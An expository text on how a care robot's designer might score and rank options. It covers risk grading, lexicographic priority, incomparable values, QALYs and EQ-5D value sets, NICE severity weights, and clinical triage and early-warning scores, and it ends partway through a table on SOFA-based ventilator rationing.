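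Carmakers add grades instead of multiplying them. Under the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, engineers grade a hazard's severity, how often or how long people are exposed to it, and how well a driver could control it. A total of 7 puts the hazard in class A, and a total of 10 puts it in class D, which has the strictest requirements. Adding makes sense if each step up a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. Krisper accepts that the scales are roughly logarithmic but finds their boundaries unclear. For example, one exposure grade covers situations that occur "a few times per year" and the next covers "once a month or more often". Krisper estimates that moving a borderline hazard from class D to class C halves the development effort, which gives a manufacturer a strong reason to prefer the lower grade.

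*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against graded scores, partly because they can hide differences of several orders of magnitude. It does so after considering the defence that they are simple and transparent and need little data. Krisper would replace grades with measured quantities and probability distributions, while Cox asks only for caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind each grade. A care robot's designer can partly follow Krisper. Hours until harm and the probability of harm are already on ratio scales, and there is no good reason to turn them into grades. Severity is harder to measure, so grades may be the best option for it.

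### When a single number can exist

A designer might give up arithmetic on the scores and ask only that a better action gets a higher number. Even this requires the comparisons to be *complete*, meaning that for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. They must also be *transitive*, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The majority rule in the tuberculosis example was not transitive. It ranked the options in a circle, so each option would have needed a higher number than itself.

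For a finite list of options, the two conditions are sufficient, because the designer can score each option by the number of options it is at least as good as. If the options vary smoothly, as doses and probabilities do, adding a *continuity* condition guarantees that scores exist, as the economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s. Continuity requires that if one option is better than another, small enough changes to either do not reverse the order.

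A score obtained in this way is only ordinal. Any relabelling that keeps the order represents the same comparisons equally well, so proving that a score exists does not justify adding two scores together.

### Strict priority

Many people think that some values should always come before others. A robot might be told to maximise a resident's chance of surviving the night and to consider her comfort only when two options give exactly the same chance. Economists call this a *lexicographic* ordering because a dictionary sorts words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

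This ordering is complete and transitive, but no real-valued score can represent it if both values vary continuously. Suppose one did, with comfort running from 0 to 1.

1. For each chance of survival, the score at comfort 1 is higher than the score at comfort 0, so the scores for that chance span an interval on the number line.
2. A higher chance of survival always wins, so its whole interval lies above the interval for any lower chance. No two intervals overlap.
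3. Every interval contains a fraction, and since the intervals don't overlap, each chance of survival has a fraction of its own.
4. There are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there are not enough fractions to go round. The score therefore cannot exist.

In *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020) credit this impossibility to Debreu and identify exactly when it arises. A single number can represent strict priority only if the levels of every value except the least important can be numbered one by one, as whole numbers or fractions can. Each level of the more important value can then have its own interval on the number line, which contains the levels of the less important value.

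Real programs round their figures, so a large weight can have the same effect as strict priority. If a robot records survival in whole percentage points and comfort from 0 to 10, a weight of 11 on each percentage point is enough, because no difference in comfort can exceed 10. If it records survival to a hundredth of a percentage point, it needs a weight of 11 per hundredth, or 1,100 per point, and the weight per point grows without limit as the steps get finer. Even with whole percentage points, the weight of 11 fails if somebody later adds a second comfort score from 0 to 10, because comfort can then outweigh a percentage point of survival by 20 to 11.

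Probably no one wants strict priority for a finely measured value. If survival had strict priority over comfort, a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival would outweigh a night of severe pain, and comfort would almost never count, because exact ties in survival almost never occur. Ignoring small differences in survival, say those under one percentage point, would address this but can produce a cycle in the rankings.

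| Option | Survival (per cent) | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0 | 9 |
| B | 90.8 | 6 |
| C | 91.6 | 3 |

A beats B on comfort, B beats C on comfort, and C beats A on survival, which forms a cycle. Rounding every figure to the nearest whole point before comparing removes the cycle, and C wins. However, rounding creates arbitrary boundaries, so 90.4 and 90.6 count as a full point apart while 90.6 and 91.4 count as equal.

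### Options that may have no order

Completeness is the more disputed condition among philosophers. Andersson and Hsieh (2025) survey the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. In the best-known case, from Joseph Raz, someone must choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the legal career, such as slightly higher pay, would make it the better one. A small raise doesn't seem to do that, so apparently the careers are not equally good either.

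Ruth Chang named this the *small-improvement argument*. It also applies in medicine. A patient may think an operation that would probably lengthen her life is neither better nor worse than staying at home with her husband, and she may still think so after learning that recovery takes a day less than she expected. Giving each option a single score can't represent her view. If the scores had been equal, the shorter recovery would have made the operation better, and if they had differed, one option would already have been better.

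Raz concludes that such options are *incomparable*. Chang thinks they are comparable, but in a fourth way that she calls being *on a par*. To compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with each earlier sculptor, including Michelangelo.

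Elson (2014) replies in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument may be a sorites, in which a premise can look true at every step and still lead to a false conclusion. In the ancient example, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does.

Others think the small-improvement argument shows only that "better than" is vague. "Bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs does not resolve, and perhaps "better than" does too, with the two careers being one of them. Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the argument fails because it doesn't distinguish this kind of vagueness from incomparability. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but his argument depends on a principle about comparatives to which several philosophers have offered counterexamples. A simpler reply is that one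 career is better, but we don't know which.

If the difficulty comes from ignorance, the robot should gather more facts or ask someone who has them, but if it comes from vagueness or parity, more facts may not help and asking more questions could waste time.

Whatever the diagnosis, the robot still has to act. It could pick at random whenever neither option is better, but a series of such choices can leave it with an option worse than one it gave up. Suppose it has booked a choir visit with tea for a resident, and a garden trip is neither better nor worse. It switches to the trip, and later to a choir visit without tea, which is also neither better nor worse than the trip. Each switch looked acceptable, but the resident has lost her tea without gaining anything. To avoid this, the program can record the options it has given up and reject anything worse than one of them.

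Wlodek Rabinowicz offers an account of parity that a program could use. One option is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. A designer could represent each permissible preference by a set of weights, and have the program rank one option above another only when it scores higher under every set.

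### Keeping more than one number

In the earlier example of the woman who refused her tablet, suppose the robot could also call her daughter, who is less likely than the clinician to know what to do. Benefit has a weight of 1, and people disagree about whether autonomy should have a weight of 1, 3 or something in between.

| Option | Profile (benefit, autonomy) | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 3 |
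|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call the clinician | +2, −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Call the daughter | +1, −1 | 0 | −2 |

The profiles alone show that calling the clinician is better than calling the daughter, since it has more benefit and the same effect on autonomy. This conclusion passes the relabelling test even on ordinal scales. The profiles do not rank calling the clinician against accepting the refusal. The result is a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. More pairs are left unranked as the designer adds scores. If the scores are independent and never tie, the chance that one of two options is at least as good as the other on every score is one in two with two scores and one in sixteen with five.

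Using a range of weights ranks more pairs of options, but it requires scores that can be added. If everyone agreed that the weight on autonomy was at most 1.5, calling the clinician would score at least +0.5 and beat accepting the refusal. The designer needs to compare the options at each weight, not just look at their ranges. The clinician's total runs from −1 to +1 and the daughter's from −2 to 0, so the ranges overlap, but calling the clinician scores 1 point higher at every weight.

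Strict priority levels leave few pairs of options unranked and need no weights between levels. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner of this kind, using the example of a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. When someone is standing in its way, the robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near an operating theatre. Its first priority is never to do anything dangerous, its second is never to annoy anyone, and its third covers its goals of arriving and of arriving without delay.

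With this order the robot asks politely, because both plans are safe and only the horn annoys people. For an urgent delivery, its operators can rank the goals above not annoying anyone, and the robot then uses the horn. Near the operating theatre it still asks, however urgent the delivery, because safety still ranks highest. Grandi and colleagues recommend that operators never be able to rank the goals above safety. They also note that the planner can always explain why it preferred one plan to another by naming the value, or set of values, that decided between them. A weighted sum rarely gives such a clear explanation.

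Within a level, the planner can rank one plan above another when it satisfies all the same values and at least one more, but this leaves some pairs unranked. It can instead count the values each plan satisfies, which treats them as equally important. Comparing two plans is quick, but finding the best plan is as hard as the hardest standard planning problems, so a robot may have to settle for a good one. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their planner is less suited to values that an action can satisfy by degrees. For example, delays of ten seconds and ten minutes both count as "delayed". A person also has to decide when a delivery is urgent enough to change the order of priority.

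Badea's (2022) Multi-valued Action Reasoning System, described in *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, ranks considerations in levels and adds the scores within each level, with weights if the designer wants them. It moves down a level only if the totals tie. In his example, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could take some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking it scores +1 for Hal's life, −1 for Carla's life and −1 for property, and not taking it scores the reverse. If only Hal's life is on the top level, he takes the insulin. If both lives are on the top level, each action totals 0 there, so the system moves down to property and Hal does not take the insulin.

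That tie depends on scoring every effect as +1, 0 or −1. Hal will die without insulin, whereas taking Carla's only endangers her. Badea allows scores in between. If the effect on Carla's life counts for half as much as the effect on Hal's, taking the insulin totals +0.5 on the top level and leaving it totals −0.5. Hal then takes it, and the program never evaluates property.

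## Estimating benefit and harm in the clinic

Badea's program can count the danger to Carla as half of Hal's loss only if someone gives it that ratio. Health economists have been estimating figures of this kind for about fifty years. Their usual unit is the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), a year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality, where full health is 1 and death is 0. Four years at a weight of 0.5 make 2 QALYs, as do two years in full health. A treatment's benefit is the number of QALYs it adds compared with the baseline, and its harm is the number it takes away.

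### From a questionnaire to a weight

Economists usually start with a standard description of the patient's health. The EQ-5D questionnaire covers five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version, EQ-5D-5L, has five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. The older EQ-5D-3L has three levels and 243 states. The answers form a profile such as 21221, where each digit is the level of one dimension.

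The digits show only order, so adding them would fail the relabelling test. A *value set* replaces each digit with a deduction from 1. Researchers estimate these deductions from interviews with the public. The table applies the three-level value set that Paul Dolan published for the UK in 1997. The patient has some problems with walking and usual activities, and her pain is first moderate and then extreme.

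| | Moderate pain (21221) | Extreme pain (21231) |
|---|---|---|
| Full health | 1 | 1 |
| Any problem at all | −0.081 | −0.081 |
| Walking | −0.069 | −0.069 |
| Usual activities | −0.036 | −0.036 |
| Pain | −0.123 | −0.386 |
| Any dimension at the worst level | 0 | −0.269 |
| Value | 0.691 | 0.159 |

Changing one digit removes more than three quarters of the value. About half of the drop comes from the last deduction, which applies once no matter how many dimensions are at the worst level.

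### Four ways to ask

The deductions come from asking people to value a sample of states. In the formulas below, S is the state being valued, F is full health and D is being dead.

| Method | What people do | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Choose between the state for certain and a treatment with chance *p* of full health and 1 − *p* of immediate death. The interviewer varies *p* until they cannot choose. | *p* |
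| Time trade-off | Choose between *t* years in the state and a shorter time, *x* years, in full health. The interviewer varies *x* until they cannot choose. | *x* / *t* |
| Rating scale | Mark the state, full health and being dead on a line from 0 to 100. | (S − D) / (F − D) |
| Discrete choice | Say which of two described states is better, for many pairs. | (V_S − V_D) / (V_F − V_D) |

The first two formulas come from setting the values of the two options equal. The gamble has an expected value of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the state is also worth *p*. In the time trade-off, *t* years in the state are worth the same as *x* years at a value of 1, so the state is worth *x*/*t*. On the rating scale, if a patient puts her state at 65, full health at 95 and being dead at 5, the state's value is (65 − 5)/(95 − 5) = 60/90, or about 0.67.

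In a discrete choice study, V is a strength of preference that a statistical model infers from how people divide. A common model is

share choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

An even split means V_A equals V_B, while a split of 73 to 27 means V_A is higher by about 1. These strengths have no natural zero, so researchers also need choices that involve death, or time trade-off answers, to place them on the QALY scale.

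Suppose the woman with moderate pain would trade ten years in her present state for seven healthy years, which gives the state a value of 0.7. She would accept a gamble over the same ten years only if the chance of full health were at least 85 per cent, which gives a value of 0.85. A cure lasting ten years is then worth (1 − 0.7) × 10 = 3 QALYs by her first answer and (1 − 0.85) × 10 = 1.5 by her second. This difference could decide whether a health service pays for the cure. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments are worth their cost. Since April 2026, its standard threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. At those rates, the cure would justify a cost of £75,000 to £105,000 by her first answer and half as much by her second.

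The two answers can differ without either being a mistake. The gamble carries a chance of dying at once, so someone who dislikes risk will ask for better odds, which raises the value. The time trade-off gives a lower value because it removes years from the end of life, and many people care less about those years than about the next few. If she discounts each later year by 3.5 per cent, the rate NICE uses, her trade-off implies a value of about 0.74. She would have to discount by about 18 per cent a year for it to imply 0.85, so discounting is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In 2002 the economist Han Bleichrodt argued that the biases in the gamble, such as people's strong aversion to losses, mostly raise its values, while those in the time trade-off work in both directions and partly cancel.

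### The value set now in force in the UK

On 27 August 2026 NICE switched to a new UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 adults, mostly by video. Each person valued ten health states by time trade-off. The interviews covered 102 states, and the researchers estimated values for the other 3,023 with a statistical model. Anxiety or depression and usual activities count for more than they did in the 1997 set.

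The choice of value set has little effect on population averages but a larger effect on the scores of very sick people. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) used both the new UK set and a 2018 set for England to score 7,169 adults' answers to a 2017 household survey. The 2018 set combined time trade-off with discrete choice, and NICE never adopted it because reviewers had doubts about its data and modelling.

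| | UK set | England set |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| Those who called their health "bad" | 0.501 | 0.529 |
| Those who called their health "very bad" | 0.243 | 0.313 |
| Worst possible state | −0.567 | −0.285 |

For someone at the "very bad" average, ten more years of life in the same state are worth 2.4 QALYs on the UK set and 3.1 on the England set. Cheng and colleagues caution that the two studies differed in their samples and models as well as their questions, so the gap does not reflect the valuation method alone. They add that no external standard can show which set is more accurate.

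Until August 2026 NICE required analysts to convert five-level EQ-5D answers to the old three-level scale with a statistical mapping. *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set* (Mumford, Candlish and colleagues, 2026) compared this mapping with the new value set across all 3,125 health states. The values differed by more than 0.05 in 70.5 per cent of them. In 1,425 of the 12,500 pairs of states where one dimension gets worse by one level and the rest stay the same, the mapped value went up, so a program using the mapping could have recorded a patient's decline as a benefit. The new set produced no such reversals.

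Estimated benefit also depends on which country's value set is used. *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* applied different national value sets to two multinational trials. The largest and smallest estimated gains in quality of life differed by 0.013 on average in one trial and 0.008 in the other, about three times the variation from different ways of filling in missing data.

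### States worse than death, and disability weights

Some people say they would rather die than live in certain states. An ordinary time trade-off can't record this, because nobody can offer fewer than zero healthy years. Interviewers therefore add ten healthy years before the ten years in the state, and ask how many healthy years, *x*, would be just as good as the whole twenty. Setting 10 + 10 × value equal to *x* gives

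value = (*x* − 10) / 10.

Someone who would accept four healthy years instead of the twenty gives the state a value of −0.6. The lowest possible answer, *x* = 0, gives −1. The worst state's value of −0.567 in the new UK set means that, on average, people would give up more than half of ten healthy years to avoid the ten years in that state that follow.

The *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY), which global health agencies use, counts losses instead of gains:

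DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with the condition × disability weight).

A disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, so the scale has no value for a state worse than death. If a woman lives for ten years with a condition weighted 0.3 and then dies 18 years before the age a reference table predicts, the loss is (10 × 0.3) + 18 = 21 DALYs.

Disability weights also depend on what respondents are asked. The Global Burden of Disease project, the main user of DALYs, once gave blindness a weight of about 0.6 but lowered it to about 0.2 in its 2010 revision. The early weights came from health professionals, who weighed benefits to one group of patients against benefits to another. For the revision, researchers asked members of the public which of two described people was healthier. A designer therefore shouldn't turn a disability weight into a QALY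 weight by subtracting it from 1.

### The patient's values and the public's

NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) restates its rule that values for health states should come from asking a representative sample of the UK population to make choices. The usual defence is that the public pays for the health service and anyone may come to need it. But most of the people interviewed are imagining the health state they value, and people who live in it often see it differently. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported interviews with 153 disabled people, in which 54 per cent of those with moderate or serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent.

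Respondents to the survey that Cheng and colleagues used also rated their own health from 0 to 100, which allows a rough comparison with the public's values. After adjustment for age, deprivation and other factors, the public's values for the health of people with a limiting long-term illness were 0.255 lower than for other people, and their self-ratings were 19.8 points lower. These differences are 1.24 and 1.06 standard deviations, respectively. Illness seems to count for somewhat more in the public's values than in the ratings of those who have it. This evidence is weak because the self-rating scale has no fixed point for death and respondents don't have to give anything up when they rate their health.

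Patients may rate their state higher than the public does because they have found new ways of doing things, or because they have lowered their expectations. In either case, if patients value a state at 0.85 and the public at 0.7, using the patients' figure raises the calculated benefit of keeping them alive and halves that of curing them. Public values may suit decisions about a shared budget, but there is little reason to prefer them when a robot advises a patient on her own treatment and she can speak for herself.

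### The disability objection

Suppose two people need the same drug to survive, and each would then live ten more years. One would be in full health, and the other has a disability that gives each year a value of 0.7. Saving the first gains 10 QALYs and saving the second gains 7, so a program that maximises QALYs saves the first whenever it can't save both. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because the second person suffers the disability and is then given lower priority because of it.

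Negative values make the problem worse. Schneider's chapter "The QALY is ableist", in *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health*, is about states worse than dead. The QALY scale gives these states negative values, so keeping someone alive in one counts as a loss, even if that person thinks life is well worth living. In the household survey, 1.2 per cent of people scored below zero under the new UK value set, compared with 0.7 per cent under the England set. They all lived in private households and had filled in the questionnaire themselves.

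Defenders of the QALY reply that the weight measures health, not the worth of a person. This reply is fairly convincing when a program compares two treatments for the same patient's pain, but less so when the program chooses between patients, because the weight then helps determine who lives.

A better reply is that counting each year with a disability as a full year would make curing the disability worth nothing. NICE's new value set creates a smaller version of the same conflict, because it gives most states of ill health a higher value. Suppose the value of a poor state rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and that of a milder one from 0.70 to 0.78. A drug that adds two years of life in the poor state then gains 1.1 QALYs instead of 0.8. A drug that moves someone from the poor state to the milder one for two years gains 0.46 instead of 0.60.

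Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, found this pattern when they recalculated 39 past NICE decisions. In the 17 decisions about cancer drugs, which mostly extend life, the QALYs gained rose by an average of 12.5 per cent. In the 11 about non-cancer drugs that did not extend life, including drugs for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis, they fell by 37.5 per cent. In its *Equality and health inequality impact assessment (EHIA)* (2026), NICE accepts that the change is likely to have "a disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people, and it plans to brief its committees on this. The committees can already be flexible about cost where a treatment reduces health inequalities, and can accept other measures where the EQ-5D suits a condition badly.

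One response is to count every added year of life as 1 for everyone, and to count improvements in quality only in years the patient would have lived anyway. The two people who need the drug then gain 10 each, and curing the disability still has value. But a drug that adds ten painful years scores the same as one that adds ten comfortable years. In the US, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 goes further by barring Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

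### Extra weight for severe conditions

NICE also multiplies the QALYs gained by a weight when patients have a severe condition. It uses "severe" in its own sense, to mean that patients will lose a lot of future health under current care, however they feel today. Wailoo (2024), in *Technical Support Document 23*, a guide updated in September 2026, gives the two measures, where Q_h is the QALYs that people of the same age and sex can expect and Q_c is the QALYs patients can expect with current care:

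absolute shortfall = Q_h − Q_c

proportional shortfall = (Q_h − Q_c) / Q_h

| Weight | Absolute shortfall (QALYs) | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 12 | Below 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| 1.7 | 18 or more | 0.95 or more |

If the absolute and proportional shortfalls give different weights, the higher one applies. In Wailoo's example, the patients have an average age of 62 and a third are women. With current care they can expect 6.03 QALYs after discounting, compared with 12.69 for people of the same age and sex in the general population. The absolute shortfall is 6.66 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 0.52, so the weight is 1. If current care gave the patients only 1.5 QALYs, the proportional shortfall would be 0.88 and the weight would be 1.2. A new drug that added 0.5 QALYs would then count as adding 0.6.

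Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues (2026), in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, explain that NICE chose the cut-offs so that the average weight would match the one under its previous rule, which favoured drugs that extended the lives of people close to death. NICE did not base them on a measurement of how much severity matters. The match has held, as the mean weight was 1.125 in 91 decisions under the new rule and would have been 1.116 in 464 earlier ones. The measures also treat ages differently. In the earlier decisions, every group of patients with an absolute shortfall above 18 had an average age below 20.

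The public may want NICE to give more weight to severity. *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* (2026) reports a survey of 990 people that used *person trade-offs*, in which respondents judge how many patients in one group would have to benefit to match a benefit to patients in another. The median value of a health gain rose with the proportional shortfall up to about 0.65 and then levelled off, whereas NICE's extra weight starts at 0.85. In its report of the survey, the Office of Health Economics (OHE) discloses funding from the drug industry's trade association, which would gain from more generous weights. According to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026), a larger study that it commissioned with the health department will report by the end of 2027.

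Such surveys can also conflict with a value set. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that value sets come from questions about a person's own health, while priority surveys ask how a health service should share its resources. Many people would put better quality of life ahead of longer life in care at the end of life, but the new value set shifts NICE's calculations towards longer life.

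Severity weights address only part of the disability objection. If a patient's state has a value of 0.3, an added year counts as at most 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51, about half as much as a year in full health. A patient with a stable disability and a near-normal lifespan may not meet the cut-offs for extra weight. The weights also don't help a patient whose state has a negative value, because multiplying that value makes it more negative.

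### From an average to one patient

A value describes a state, and a treatment only makes some states more likely than others. The score for an action is therefore its expected value in QALYs:

expected QALYs = sum over outcomes of (probability × years × value).

The probabilities usually start from averages across the people in a trial. Wailoo warns that trial participants are often younger and fitter than the patients who later receive the treatment. A prediction model can adjust the average for one patient's age, test results and other illnesses, as survival models do in organ allocation.

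Suppose a surgeon offers the woman with moderate pain an operation that will either cure her for ten years or kill her. Without it, she will live for ten years in her present state. The average risk of death is 5 per cent, but she has heart disease, and her risk is 20 per cent according to a prediction model. The operation's net benefit, without discounting, is 10 × (1 − risk) − 10 × (value of her present state).

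| Risk of death | Net benefit if her state is worth 0.7 | Net benefit if it is worth 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (average patient) | 9.5 − 7 = +2.5 | 9.5 − 8.5 = +1.0 |
| 20% (this patient) | 8 − 7 = +1.0 | 8 − 8.5 = −0.5 |

A program that used the average risk would recommend surgery with either value. At her own risk, the recommendation depends on which value the program uses. In the standard gamble, she said she would risk death only for at least an 85 per cent chance of full health, and this operation offers 80 per cent. A program that used her time trade-off value would therefore recommend a risk she has said she would refuse. For treatments that may kill, a standard gamble probably gives the better value, though a patient's answer to a hypothetical question does not count as consent to treatment.

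### What the machine should receive

A machine that uses these figures should receive an estimate, its range and a note of whose values it reflects. Suppose the prediction model can only place the woman's risk of death between 12 and 30 per cent, with 20 per cent as its best estimate. Her record for the operation might then read:

| Whose values, and how obtained | Value of her state | Net benefit (QALYs) | Range |
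|---|---|---|---|
| UK public, 1997 value set | 0.691 | +1.1 | +0.1 to +1.9 |
| Her own, time trade-off | 0.70 | +1.0 | 0 to +1.8 |
| Her own, standard gamble | 0.85 | −0.5 | −1.5 to +0.3 |

The ranges cover only the uncertainty about her risk of death. Uncertainty about the values themselves changes the estimate here by about as much. The record should also name the version of the value set, because NICE replaced the 1997 set in August 2026 and figures from the two are not interchangeable. A program that received only the +1.1 would recommend the operation and could not warn the surgeon that the woman would refuse it at those odds.

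## Estimating urgency in the clinic

Nothing in the woman's record for the operation depends on when the surgeon operates. That may be fine for her, but a patient with internal bleeding can gain many QALYs from an operation at noon and none from the same operation at midnight. Hospitals have several tools for distinguishing patients who can wait from those who can't, and a designer could give a machine the score from any of them. Some predict death, some predict how much care a patient will need, and some record how long experienced staff think a patient can safely wait.

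### Five-level triage

More than 70 per cent of emergency departments in the United States sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). A nurse assigns each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

| Level | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a life-saving intervention immediately |
| 2 | High-risk situation, altered mental state, or severe pain or distress |
| 3 | Stable, will probably need two or more resources |
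| 4 | Stable, will probably need one resource |
| 5 | Stable, will probably need none |

A resource is a type of test or treatment, such as blood tests, a scan or intravenous fluids, but tablets and crutches don't count. Levels 1 and 2 are therefore based on expert opinion about danger, while levels 3 to 5 are based on expected workload. A stable man who needs a blood test and an X-ray belongs on level 3 even if both could wait until morning.

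The Manchester Triage System, which is common in Europe, comes closer to measuring the time left to act. The nurse picks a flowchart for the main complaint, such as chest pain, and works down a list of warning signs until one fits. That sign places the patient in one of five levels, each with a target time for seeing a clinician: at once, or within 10, 60, 120 or 240 minutes. Emergency doctors and nurses in Manchester agreed on the system in the 1990s. The targets are based on expert opinion about how long patients can safely wait, rather than measurements of when they start to come to harm.

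Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, checked the ESI against 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. They used the care each patient later received to work out which level the patient should have been given. For example, a level 3 patient who later needed a ventilator counted as under-triaged, and one who used fewer than two resources counted as over-triaged. By this standard, nurses under-triaged 3.3 per cent of visits and over-triaged 28.9 per cent.

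The low overall rate of under-triage is weak evidence that nurses triage critically ill patients correctly, because there are few such patients. About one visit in 190 involved a life-saving intervention within an hour of arrival, and nurses had under-triaged 61 per cent of those patients. Most of the under-triaged patients were on level 2, where staff would still have seen them fairly quickly, but 14 per cent of all patients who had such an intervention were on level 3 or lower.

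Nurses also disagree with one another. In a 2018 study, Mistry, Stewart De Ramirez and colleagues gave standard written cases to 87 nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, who chose the official level 59 per cent of the time. Their agreement was 0.73 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

In the Californian data, nurses under-triaged 4.0 per cent of visits by Black patients and 3.1 per cent of visits by White patients. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the risk was 18.5 per cent higher for Black patients. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (2026) covers 74,564 children's visits for mental and behavioural health. In that study, under-triage differed little between Hispanic, Black and White children, ranging from 8.1 to 8.5 per cent, but it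 was higher for families who preferred Spanish (10.4 per cent) than English (8.3 per cent).

### Scoring one patient with NEWS2

Staff on UK hospital wards use the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), to watch for deterioration in patients. They take seven readings, look up the points for each and add up the points. The table shows the scores for an invented patient, a 70-year-old man with a chest infection, based on the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

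| Measurement | His reading | Range that scores 0 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 12–20 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 96% or more | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 111–219 | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 | 51–90 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 36.1–38.0 °C | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

The maximum total is 20. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent review at a total of 5 or 6, and an urgent or emergency response by a team with critical care skills at 7 or more. Because the man scored 6, the College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) also requires nurses to repeat the readings at least hourly. If he had scored 4, readings every four to six hours would have been enough.

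NEWS2 adds up the scores for several measurements, but its rules don't rely on the total alone. A patient who is newly confused but otherwise normal scores only 3, which would count as low risk based on the total. Because all 3 points come from one measurement, staff must still arrange an urgent review. This rule prevents normal readings from hiding a very abnormal one.

Researchers usually test such scores against death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* tested the original version, which has nearly the same scoring chart, against death in hospital within a day. Among patients with no special risk of respiratory failure, a reading from the day before a death had about a 91 per cent chance of scoring higher than a reading that was not. A threshold of 5 caught 72 per cent of the readings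 that preceded a death, but death within a day followed only 5 per cent of the readings at or above that threshold.

The score predicts less well over longer periods. In patients with COVID-19, *Prognostic value of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) and component physiology* put the corresponding figure at 77 per cent for death within two days and 65 per cent for death within thirty, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. Other tools are designed to predict over long periods. *Development and validation of QMortality risk prediction algorithm* (Hippisley-Cox and Coupland, 2017) describes one that predicts death within a year for people aged 65 and over from facts such as age, cancer, dementia and living in a care home. A frail resident might score as high risk on that tool and need nothing today, so a care robot shouldn't use it to decide whom to help first.

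A threshold can also fail when a designer applies it to a different group of patients. *The predictive power of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* examined 898 patients whom a rapid response team had already seen. A threshold of 5 flagged 92 per cent of those who died, had a cardiac arrest or had an unplanned transfer to intensive care within a day. But it also flagged 84 per cent of the others, because nearly everyone in the group was sick enough to score at least 5.

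### SOFA and MELD

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) scores each of six systems from 0 to 4: lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain. Intensive care doctors devised it in the 1990s to describe how badly a patient's organs were failing. The total, from 0 to 24, turned out to predict death in hospital, which made it attractive to officials planning for shortages.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American plans for rationing ventilators used SOFA to prioritize the patients most likely to survive. A low score therefore meant high priority, the reverse of NEWS2. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) applied three influential plans to 111,885 intensive care stays from 2014 and 2015.

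| Plan developed in | SOFA for first priority | SOFA for last priority | Deaths in first-priority group, White patients | Deaths in first-priority group, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 12 or more | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| New York | 0–7 | 12 or more | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 15 or more | 5.7% | 4.6% |

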